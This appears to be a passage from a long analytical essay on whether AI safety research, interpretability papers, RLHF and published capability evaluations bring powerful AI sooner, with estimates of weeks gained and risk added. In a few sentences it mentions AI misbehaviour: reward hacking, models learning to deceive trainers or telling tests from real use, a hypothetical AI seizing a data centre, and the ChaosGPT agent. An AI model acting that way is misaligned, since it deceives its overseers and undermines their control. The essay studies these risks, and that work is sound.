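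Anthropic also held back a product, the first version of Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out and the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Holding back Claude may have been the most consequential act of restraint by any of the three organisations. If Anthropic had released it in June 2022 and caused the same excitement as ChatGPT did that November, the commercial race would have started five months earlier. If half of those five months lasted, the middle assumption used above for GPT-3, the delay saved about ten weeks. That is more than the six weeks that may have been lost through the scaling-law research. But ten weeks is a generous estimate, because Anthropic was small and little known and might have attracted much less attention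 than OpenAI. The restraint also lasted only until a rival released something similar.

Some people thought Anthropic had promised to stay behind the leading AI companies. In the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader recalled an employee saying the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid making the race worse. The reader doubted that releasing Claude fitted this aim, since it seemed better than the models then available to the public. In *What could be more topical on the EAF...*, a post about Anthropic's ethics and strategy, a critic says that the company's leaders gave investors and staff a similar impression. The critic complains that the company later released models it described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, without clearly admitting that its policy had changed.

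Anthropic still keeps the size of its Claude models and most details of their training secret. This is now little sacrifice, because a company competing with OpenAI and Google has good commercial reasons to hide its methods. Rivals also learn what is possible from a strong new model, which is the kind of information that Conjecture tried to hide. By 2026 Amodei was asking companies to slow the development of new models, which goes much further than keeping their methods secret.

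### The induction-heads paper

Anthropic released *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) exactly a year before it published its rule, and the paper shows how hard such a rule is to apply. It studies how language models acquire in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without changing their parameters. This ability let people give GPT-3 new tasks through its prompt.

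To measure it, the team compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. If the loss is 0.4 lower at the 500th token, for example, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times (*e*^0.4) as much probability there as at the 50th.

The researchers traced much of this ability to pairs of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from one token to another. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head matches it to that record and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" again. The researchers named this second head an induction head. It works even on random sequences that the model has never seen. In larger models, some induction heads also match words that are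 only similar, such as a word and its translation.

The two heads have to be in different layers, so a one-layer model can't form induction heads. In models with more layers, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens and then stayed level. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the change showed up as a small bump in the loss curve.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. When they changed the network's design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the jump in in-context learning shifted to match. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the jump, which could have another cause. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*,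 Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) later studied how the heads form and what determines when the jump happens.

Olsson's team had good safety reasons to publish this. They wanted to understand how an ability can appear suddenly, because a dangerous one might appear the same way. One example they gave was reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the way developers score it. In-context learning also makes a model's behaviour harder to predict after it has read a long text, and in future it might allow a model to pursue a goal that training had not given it. The team published incomplete evidence partly so that other researchers could build on it.

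A developer could use the same findings to check a training run. Five billion tokens is less than 2% of the text used to train GPT-3, so a new design that shows no jump by then may not be worth training further. Developers could also test new kinds of network with little compute by having them complete a repeated pattern.

### What developers did with it

Developers soon used the paper in this second way. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens, *n*. *Interpretability externalities case study* describes a design from December 2022 called H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", which replaces most of the attention with a method whose computation grows as *n* log *n*. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the computation for attention by 10,000, but for the other method by only about 170. H3's designers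 credited the induction-heads paper as an inspiration. They trained small models to complete repeated patterns, saw where earlier alternatives to attention failed, and built H3 to do better. The designers of Hyena, a successor to H3, also drew on the paper.

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied in 2023 that people had credited interpretability for improvements before, but as far as he knew none had ended up in the best models. He put this down to Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that make use of more compute tend to win. But later that year, "Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" introduced a related type of network and also tested it on an induction-head task. Companies including Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

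This is evidence of a capabilities externality, though its size is hard to estimate. The line of research behind H3 began before 2022, and its designers also used an older test of whether a network can recall matching pairs. They might have reached a similar design without Anthropic's paper, perhaps a few months later. If interpretability includes informal studies of how attention behaves, its contribution to capabilities is larger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits such studies with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models and calls for research into methods that lead to more of them.

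### Soares's case for restraint

In 2023 Soares argued that interpretability researchers should no longer publish all their work if their field starts to succeed. He still supported the research, but if it produced an understanding of AI deep enough to advance capabilities significantly, he wanted researchers to keep that understanding among themselves. He knew this would slow their work, so he suggested a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger AI.

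The best argument for his view is that as interpretability becomes more useful for safety, it probably also becomes more useful for capabilities. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks that checking a model for deception may require understanding it well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who could do that could probably also design a much better network. If he is right, the fact that interpretability has been harmless so far is weak evidence that it will stay harmless, because researchers have not yet understood much.

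Bushnaq gave this opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan, who also consulted Soares and others for *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no rule fits every case. They advised researchers to publish widely when a result has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise to show it first to a few trusted people and organisations. They also warned that a small number of decisions will probably account for most of the good or harm, so a group that has published five minor results without trouble shouldn't assume that a major one will be safe. Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, also decides what to publish project by project.

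Other contributors wanted to apply judgement earlier, when choosing what to study. Stephen Casper told Hobbhahn and Chan that if work is too risky to publish, researchers should often not do it at all. Neel Nanda, a main author of the induction-heads paper, agreed that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish. He was concerned about direct effects on capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example, but thought it hopeless to track indirect effects. He told newcomers to stop worrying, since a first project almost never changes anything. In the discussion of H3, a commenter proposed studying the values of models instead of how Transformers work in general, because discoveries about values would be more useful for alignment than for anything else.

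In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biologists, security experts and nuclear scientists handle dangerous information. They point out that a group can publish a withheld result later but can't withdraw a published one. They want AI companies to set up review boards for catastrophic risks and to store sensitive findings in private, date-stamped archives, so that researchers could prove they made a discovery first without publishing it.

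Soares acknowledged in 2018 that delaying publication leaves others less time to build on a result, and that they may waste effort discovering it independently in the meantime. If safety researchers have only a few years, a two-year delay may make publishing a result much less useful.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping research secret makes its mistakes harder to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third team found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. If either group had kept its work private, nobody would have noticed the conflict. A company that relied on the private result to judge its model's safety could have made a serious mistake.

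A closed field also attracts fewer people. Commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne wrote that academics have to publish something, and that some of his colleagues steadily publish papers that advance capabilities. He thought that if interesting open problems drew them into interpretability, they would probably choose the dual-use ones, but that this would still be an improvement. Critics answered that publicity also attracts developers, and cited H3 and Hyena as evidence.

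The harm from secrecy depends on how researchers expect interpretability to succeed. A single great insight could come from a small, closed group. But if the field needs reliable tools, as another commenter argued, thousands of people have to use them, report faults and make small improvements. The commenter would accept AI arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone examine their own models.

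The earlier estimate was that halving the time left before superintelligence adds up to one percentage point of risk. By that estimate, this trade adds up to about 0.15 points if five years remain (log₂(60/54)) and almost 0.6 if only 18 months do. Good tools could easily reduce risk by 0.15 points. Offsetting almost 0.6 points would be harder, because companies would have little time left to act on what the tools revealed.

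A small safety group may be bad at keeping secrets. *Why is it important whether governments or industry projects* considers a group that expects its research to produce dangerous ideas and intends to keep them confidential. If the group protects information less well than a large AI company, funders may have good reason to discourage the project. Conjecture's 30-person calculation supports this concern, and Soares's proposed network across several organisations would have to trust many more than 30 people.

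Interpretability researchers have mostly chosen to publish openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's unsolved problems. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and several safety groups, and included Nanda and Bushnaq. That year Anthropic also released software that lets outsiders trace the steps of a model's calculations. Openness seems the better choice for existing interpretability research because the work's known effect on capabilities is modest and the field still needs more people to check its results. Bushnaq's warning will apply if someone learns to read a model well enough to rebuild it by hand.

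## The argument that safety researchers contribute too little to matter

Secrecy has costs, and safety researchers have no reason to bear them if their work hardly speeds up AI. Many of them think it doesn't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies put far more effort into making AI stronger than safety researchers put into all their work.
2. Companies would soon make most of the same discoveries anyway.
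3. Safety research therefore brings powerful AI forward by a negligible amount.
4. So the fear of speeding up AI shouldn't stop anyone from doing safety research or publishing it.

### Who makes the argument

In 2023 Nate Soares posted *Request*, which asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities as an end in itself. He exempted alignment researchers whose work advances them as an unwanted by-product, though he said some of these researchers accept trade-offs he would refuse.

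Some of the people who replied thought safety research did very little to advance capabilities. One cited ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. OpenAI described the tests when it released the model, and this may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 plan and carry out tasks by itself. The commenter guessed that the tests sped up this work by a few weeks at most, since other people were already building similar tools. Another claimed that research on transparency had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone offered Hyena, a network design that drew on Anthropic's induction-heads paper, as a counterexample.

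Paul Christiano had made the argument more carefully that January, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said people should expect that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress", because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and each extra person adds less to a field where many already work. He accepted that the details of a case could overturn this, but complained that critics mostly didn't look at those details realistically. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that capabilities progress needs little theory.

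### How many people work on each side

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The figures come from team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork. One reader noticed that the new version had raised the numbers for past years, and calculated that the true current figures might be 50 to 100% higher than estimated, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

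The number of technical safety researchers has grown by 21% a year, and another reader estimated that the capabilities field grows by 30 to 40% a year. If both rates continue, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher will fall by 7 to 14% a year.

AI companies don't publish how many researchers they have. The columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count their safety staff from public sources. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but didn't provide their own. The employee total includes people who don't do research, such as sales staff, and leaves out Meta, Chinese companies and universities.

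Headcount is also becoming less informative because AI now does some of the research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute, and 12% of the compute for research done by AI itself. But Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the 6% excludes some of the dual-use research under debate. Anthropic also cautioned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

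Comparing a safety group's budget with spending on data centres understates the group's share of AI research, because most of that spending doesn't pay for research. A group that spends $10 million a year accounts for 0.0025% of a world total of $400 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute for answering customers' questions.

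In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending measured research effort, Anthropic's effort would have grown about 90-fold in three years, taking that quarter at an annual rate. Companies need chips for experiments, but a good idea can come from a small experiment, like the tests behind H3.

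### Five weeks in ten years

Suppose 7,000 people are working to make AI more capable and 700 are doing technical safety research. If a tenth of the safety work is also useful for capabilities, it adds the equivalent of 70 people to the 7,000, or 1%. If progress is proportional to the number of people, the safety researchers' contribution would make ten years of progress arrive about five weeks sooner.

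With diminishing returns the effect is smaller. If progress grows as the number of people raised to a power λ, the time saved is

10 years × (1 − 0.99^λ)

With λ at 0.5, this comes to about two and a half weeks. But if a third of the safety work were useful for capabilities instead of a tenth, the proportional version would give about 17 weeks. Nobody has measured that fraction, and the result depends on it more than on the headcounts.

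We can convert this into risk using the forum commenter's guess from earlier sections, that halving the time left before superintelligence reduces the future's value by up to 1%. Shortening the time by 1% would then add up to log₂(1 / 0.99), or about 0.015, percentage points of risk, whether ten years remain or two. All technical safety research together would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.015 points. Most people who think the research helps at all would expect a larger reduction.

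Five weeks is also a small allowance for a whole field over ten years. If ARC Evals's tests brought powerful AI forward by a few weeks, they used up most of it. But the commenter probably meant that the tests brought programs like AutoGPT forward by a few weeks, and the lasting effect would be much smaller.

### If a few papers do most of the work

Suppose instead that almost no safety papers affect capabilities, but there is a 10% chance that one published during the ten years contains a breakthrough that brings powerful AI forward by a year. The average speedup is still about five weeks, but the actual speedup will be either zero or a year.

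This changes what researchers should do. If they publish 1,000 papers in the ten years, each speeds up AI by an average of 53 minutes, and nobody would hold back a paper for that. But if they can tell in advance that only ten of the papers could contain the breakthrough, each of those ten speeds up AI by almost four days on average, and the other 990 don't speed it up at all. Checking those ten before publication would deal with the whole risk, but a researcher who reasoned from the average over all 1,000 would never check any.

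A small chance of a large speed-up is also worse than a guaranteed small one when little time is left. By the commenter's guess, with two years to go, losing five weeks for certain adds about 0.07 points of risk, while a 10% chance of losing a whole year adds 0.10.

The evidence that a few people or papers produce most of the gains is anecdotal. Mint notes that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. A machine learning expert who gave up capabilities work about ten years ago wrote on a forum that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people whose approach was unpopular at first. The expert doubted that someone else would have had the idea for GPT a month later if Alec Radford hadn't pursued it at OpenAI.

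Christiano leans toward the opposite view, that technology depends less on chance and on individuals. Yet he also guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not in the top ten, and that he sped it up by "a few tenths of a percent", or a few days. Three tenths of a percent of those four years is about four days. If he contributed that much and was near the bottom of the 100, they were together responsible for at least 30% of all progress.

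The scaling laws research shows that a small group can have a large effect. The middle estimate above was that it brought AI forward by six weeks, compared with five weeks for the entire safety field over ten years in the example. But the researchers had OpenAI's chips and the support of its executives, and an outside group that published the same formulas would probably have had less effect. So the case is mainly a warning to safety-minded people inside leading companies. Similarly, Christiano thinks the best argument that he did harm at OpenAI is that people who cared about safety helped to train language models, not that they worked on RLHF.

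### RLHF as a disputed precedent

A small group with safety aims also developed RLHF for language models. When Christiano started the first project at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use ratings from real people. Geoffrey Irving's team adapted the method to language models in 2018 and 2019 and built much of the software needed to train them. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

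Christiano defends the work on RLHF by arguing that researchers need to put a simple solution into practice before they can learn how it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need the same techniques. But he concedes that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3, and that debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before it became interesting. He thinks the most convincing argument that the work achieved little is that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others for a few years and concentrated on methods that worked on smaller models.

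Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, guessed in a comment that ChatGPT had brought in $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but he changed his mind when he learned that Habryka was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, which included internal spending by companies like Google. Christiano thought an increase of 2 to 5% might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and he estimated the overall effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks.

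Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, so he gave it three to five times the weight. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Both men were estimating the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano credited it with very little because he thought training on good dialogues would have worked nearly as well.

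Comparing two OpenAI models could help settle this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, while text-davinci-003, released just before ChatGPT, used RLHF in the usual sense. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One person who used the models nearly every day noticed a much bigger step from the original GPT-3 to 002 than from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT far better. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

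Habryka then pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot notorious for its hostile replies in February 2023. He believed, based on a guess by Gwern Branwen, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". One reply was that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF hadn't. Another was that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how bad its worst answers are. If so, the modest difference in ordinary tests understates RLHF's commercial importance. Habryka was probably right about why companies wanted RLHF, but that doesn't show how long they would have taken to develop it themselves.

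Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI. He wanted to see a team with no connection to Christiano's circle do the same work. The two disagreed about Schulman's motives, but Habryka's point also applies to other cases, because saying that someone else would have done the work is a weaker excuse when that person is also a safety researcher and could say the same.

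### How able safety researchers are

The 1% figure in the example is based on the assumption that all researchers are equally productive. If safety researchers are unusually able, and each does the work of three people in industry, their contribution rises from the work of 70 people to the work of 210. That is 2.9% of the total, or about 15 weeks in ten years.

Christiano's place in his own top 100 suggests that some safety researchers are that able. But their ability speeds up AI only when they use it for that purpose, and the example already assumes that nine tenths of safety work doesn't help capabilities. The machine learning expert who gave up capabilities work recalled having several good ideas years early, but wasn't sure they could have carried them out well. The expert thought it just as possible that asking good questions at OpenAI's lunch table would have sped the company up by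 2%. These estimates are so loose that an error of a factor of three in either direction is hard to rule out.

### When many people make the same excuse

Suppose five safety groups are about to publish the same finding, which no company would have made for another year. Each group can truthfully say that its own paper changes nothing, since the other four will publish anyway. Their individual counterfactual effects therefore add up to zero, even though together the papers give companies the finding a year early.

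The sum of individual effects can also be too large. A reader of Christiano's post gave the example of two founders who would never have started their company without each other. Each can claim the whole company as their counterfactual effect, so their effects add up to two companies when there is only one. Individual effects are therefore a poor guide to what a group has done.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, has had to answer this objection about his investing. His policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's founders would have raised the money just as easily from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, so his refusal would hardly have slowed AI. But he acknowledged that his critics had "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective". FDT is functional decision theory, under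 which people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If all worried investors refuse, AI companies may have less money or find it harder to recruit, even if a single refusal would change nothing.

Tallinn cited Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, as someone who had used this reasoning to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he hadn't used it. He thinks people's decisions are too loosely connected for FDT to apply, and that the only people whose decisions are linked closely enough to yours may be copies of you in other universes. He declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

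Tallinn's case also shows a limit to the objection. If ordinary venture capitalists would have supplied the money, even a refusal by every investor who worried about AI would have delayed Anthropic very little. The joint effect is large only when the people who share the reasoning are hard to replace with people who don't.

The objection doesn't need an unusual decision theory when one person really decides for many. A funder with 200 grants to make, or a teacher who tells every new researcher not to worry, should count the effect of the whole group. The five weeks in the example is already the group's total, so the objection doesn't increase it. But that total depends on who is in the group. One forum commenter thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI might arrive five to ten years later. Many people at those companies joined for safety reasons and believe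 the others would carry on without them.

### Discounting the benefits as well

In the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it must have been "net-neutral". Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and said that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. That is a good defence of the benefits, but companies also got RLHF sooner, so he has to count any harm from its early arrival too.

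In the example, one of 700 safety researchers speeds up AI by about 75 minutes over ten years, and also does about a 700th of whatever good the field does. Dividing both the harm and the good by 700 leaves their ratio unchanged, so the small harm per researcher doesn't by itself show that the good outweighs it.

A better reason to discount the harm more than the benefit is that safety researchers do only a small part of the work that advances capabilities but most of the work that advances safety. If they stopped, AI would become more capable at almost the same speed, while safety research would nearly cease. The argument is strongest for research that companies have little commercial reason to do, and much weaker for work like RLHF, which companies wanted for their products. Some people in the field have concluded that safety researchers should let companies develop such methods and study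 the problems that remain.

Conjecture would put the burden of proof on the researcher. It argues that anyone who thinks unaligned AI has more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence than people usually do before speeding up public progress. The fact that safety researchers are a small share of the world's researchers would not meet that standard, because it isn't evidence about the particular finding.

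## The argument for sharing what is known about AI capabilities

Conjecture wants strong evidence before anyone publishes something that could speed up AI, so it treats not publishing as the safe default. In July 2023 Paul Christiano argued against that default for information about what existing language models can and can't do. He thought that publishing this information lowers the risk from AI even if it attracts more investment, and that keeping the public ignorant could itself lead to catastrophe.

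Christiano wrote at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), then part of a nonprofit he ran. The group was testing language-model agents, programs like AutoGPT that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. Christiano wanted it to publish its test tasks, its results, and detailed descriptions of where agents succeed and fail. He was also willing to include small improvements in agent design if they were hard to separate from the results. ARC Evals was more cautious, and its report on GPT-4 and Claude that August left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built its agents.

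Christiano argued that people handle AI better when they know what it can do. He argued separately that progress in agents, a likely side effect of publishing, may do little harm or even some good.

### What people might do with the knowledge

Developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their own models. For example, how much a company should spend on protecting a model from thieves depends on how much damage a thief could do with it. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected governments to base policy on information about dangerous abilities, unless an alarming event, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, prompted them to act first. He thought the information would matter most over the next few years, since the dangers would probably become obvious later.

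He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times the harm from faster progress. The people pushing hardest to build stronger AI already used the models every day, so they had the least to learn from a report. They were also running short of chips and trained staff, which limited what extra enthusiasm could achieve. He also doubted that secrecy would delay the discovery of simple tricks for long. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

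If "tens of percent" means a 20% reduction in risk, and that benefit is five to ten times the harm, then the harm equals 2 to 4% of the risk. Publishing would do more harm than good if better understanding reduced the risk by less than that. The case for publishing therefore depends on whether people act on what they learn.

### Better agents and the jump that comes later

A company can make an agent more capable by training a stronger model or by writing better software around an existing one. Christiano preferred improving the software because it divides a task into steps that people can read. An agent that picks each step because a person would approve of it should reject a harmful plan once a step reveals the harm. Better software also lets a company reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to learn to deceive their trainers.

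Christiano also argued that slowing work on agents would lead to a larger jump in capabilities later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, cheap improvements would remain unmade until agents became profitable, and companies would then make them all quickly. This is the hardware overhang argument applied to software. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day now, progress would be half a day slower later, because companies would already have used up those improvements. He considered estimates from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

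The half day could still make up for the whole one if later days are more valuable. Let *c* be the fraction of a day that comes back and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The effect of speeding up by one day, measured in days at today's value, is

*c* × *v* − 1

Christiano thought a day with very powerful AI systems was probably worth twice as much to technical safety researchers as a day in 2023 (*v* = 2). If half of a day lost in 2023 is regained later (*c* = 0.5), the gain exactly offsets the loss. He expected the value of time to rise even faster for policy, and if *v* is 4, the net gain is worth one 2023 day. But if no time is regained, the whole day is lost, however valuable later days are.

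The argument doesn't justify every speed-up. If all kinds of progress moved ahead by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, so across all of them, later slowdowns can't offset the gain on average. Christiano thought faster software progress would be partly offset by slower progress later, while a day gained through more chips would lead to substantial further gains. He believed the world would be safer if someone had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, because the easy ways to scale up would have run out sooner. By 2023, though, he expected faster progress in general to do more harm than good, and he strongly discouraged people from trying to improve safety by speeding up AI agents.

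### Readers who accepted only the case for public knowledge

Oliver Habryka thought that publishing what models can do was probably good, but he rejected the argument about agents because he expected companies to train them by reinforcement learning on whole tasks instead of assembling them from readable steps. These agents would do more of their planning inside the network, where nobody could check it. Christiano offered to bet that writing out reasoning and using tools would make a growing difference to what models could do.

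Both predictions have partly come true. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, reasons at length before it answers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that o1 could complete programming tasks that take a person 40 minutes, up from 4 minutes for GPT-4. But much of the later progress came from the kind of training Habryka expected. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Christiano's claim that agents are unusually safe applies much less to agents trained this way.

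Another reader was also less sure than Christiano about agents, but thought public understanding was reason enough to publish. Christiano replied that either argument was enough on its own, and that public understanding was probably the more important one. The reader also worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals's tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. A member of ARC Evals answered that its report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which also made models hard to compare.

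Some readers questioned the argument about a later jump. One pointed out that people who work on agents now are also learning how to build them, so they'll turn the next strong model into a powerful agent more quickly. Another noted that the argument holds only if the next jump in ability isn't the fatal one.

The most practical suggestion was to compare a test with what users would do anyway. Someone had already used AutoGPT to make ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity. If people will try this with every new model, testers add little danger by trying it first under controlled conditions, though it is harder to defend building a much better version than anyone else would have built.

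### Cotra's survey and the unilateralist's curse

Christiano accepted that a small group shouldn't act alone against the judgement of its peers, but he believed that most safety researchers agreed with him. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked them a similar question that September. She wanted her organization to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but she thought the benefits were greater. The measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would let companies and governments tie precautions to capabilities.

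Cotra wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse, which Conjecture had tried to counter by consulting outsiders before publishing. Asking peers helps because a majority is much less likely to be wrong than the most optimistic funder. Suppose 11 funders consider a project whose true value is −1, and each estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each funder has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project beneficial. If any funder can pay for it alone, there is an 85% chance that at least one will. If a majority has to agree, the chance that the project is funded falls to about 0.4%. A funder who is much more optimistic than its peers should therefore doubt its own estimate.

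Cotra wrote to 47 senior people who had worked full time on reducing AI risk for several years, and 30 replied. Of these, 25 thought the programme would be positive or leaned towards that view, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions had been less confident, with 16 liking the programme at once and 11 feeling torn. Most said they had thought the question through themselves instead of deferring to others.

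Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had opposed the plan, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18. The way respondents were chosen and surveyed is a more serious problem. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, and told them at the start that she wanted to launch the programme. One reader complained that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. It wasn't anonymous either, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to agree with her, and a bias that respondents share doesn't average out as random errors do.

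Cotra had taken some precautions. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to MIRI, and she invited respondents to name people or schools of thought she had missed, but nobody did. She disclosed her marriage to Christiano, which meant that ARC Evals couldn't apply for the money. At least two well-known critics of AI companies felt able to express doubts under their own names.

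Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people need to see what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real dangers and make everyone feel safer than they were. He also thought that even an accurate warning might achieve nothing, because he knew of no workable plan for responding to it. He wanted people to work immediately on hard limits on AI capabilities. He could imagine tests helping to set and enforce those limits, but didn't expect them to be used that way.

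Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the grants would pay for. He opposed spending $5 million to train a leading language model on a large variety of game environments. That run would create a more capable agent. He thought smaller fine-tuning runs, which adjust an existing model, were probably good if they cost less than about $1 million. Such runs can reveal what the model could do with a little more training.

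Open Philanthropy went ahead, and companies and governments were soon making promises that relied on such measurements. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and several governments agreed to share information about testing. In a later call for proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. That warning supports Soares's concern about false reassurance, but Open Philanthropy responded by paying for better tests.

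### What rivals learn about each other

Published test results also inform competitors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied whether this makes a race more dangerous. In their mathematical model, two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that the first state wins is

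*e*^(*m* *k*₁) / (*e*^(*m* *k*₁) + *e*^(*m* *k*₂))

The winner then uses the technology, and a disaster strikes both states with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. When the decisiveness of the race, *m*, is 0, both states have an equal chance of winning whatever they do. A state that leads by 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1, and 95% of the time when *m* is 6.

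If both states' capabilities are public and one state is far ahead, neither has much reason to neglect safety. The leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the other state can't catch up by being reckless. If the states are close, both may give up safety for a small advantage. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is Δ/*η*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and *η* is the harm it suffers if it loses to its rival. With *η* at 0.9, reducing the lead from 0.45 to 0.09 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%.

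If each state knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts corners on safety because it is probably behind. Cutting corners is unnecessary when the state's rival is so far ahead that it won't help, or so weak that the rival isn't much of a threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private knowledge was more dangerous than public knowledge in all but highly decisive races. In their plotted example, public knowledge became more dangerous only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, rose above 6.

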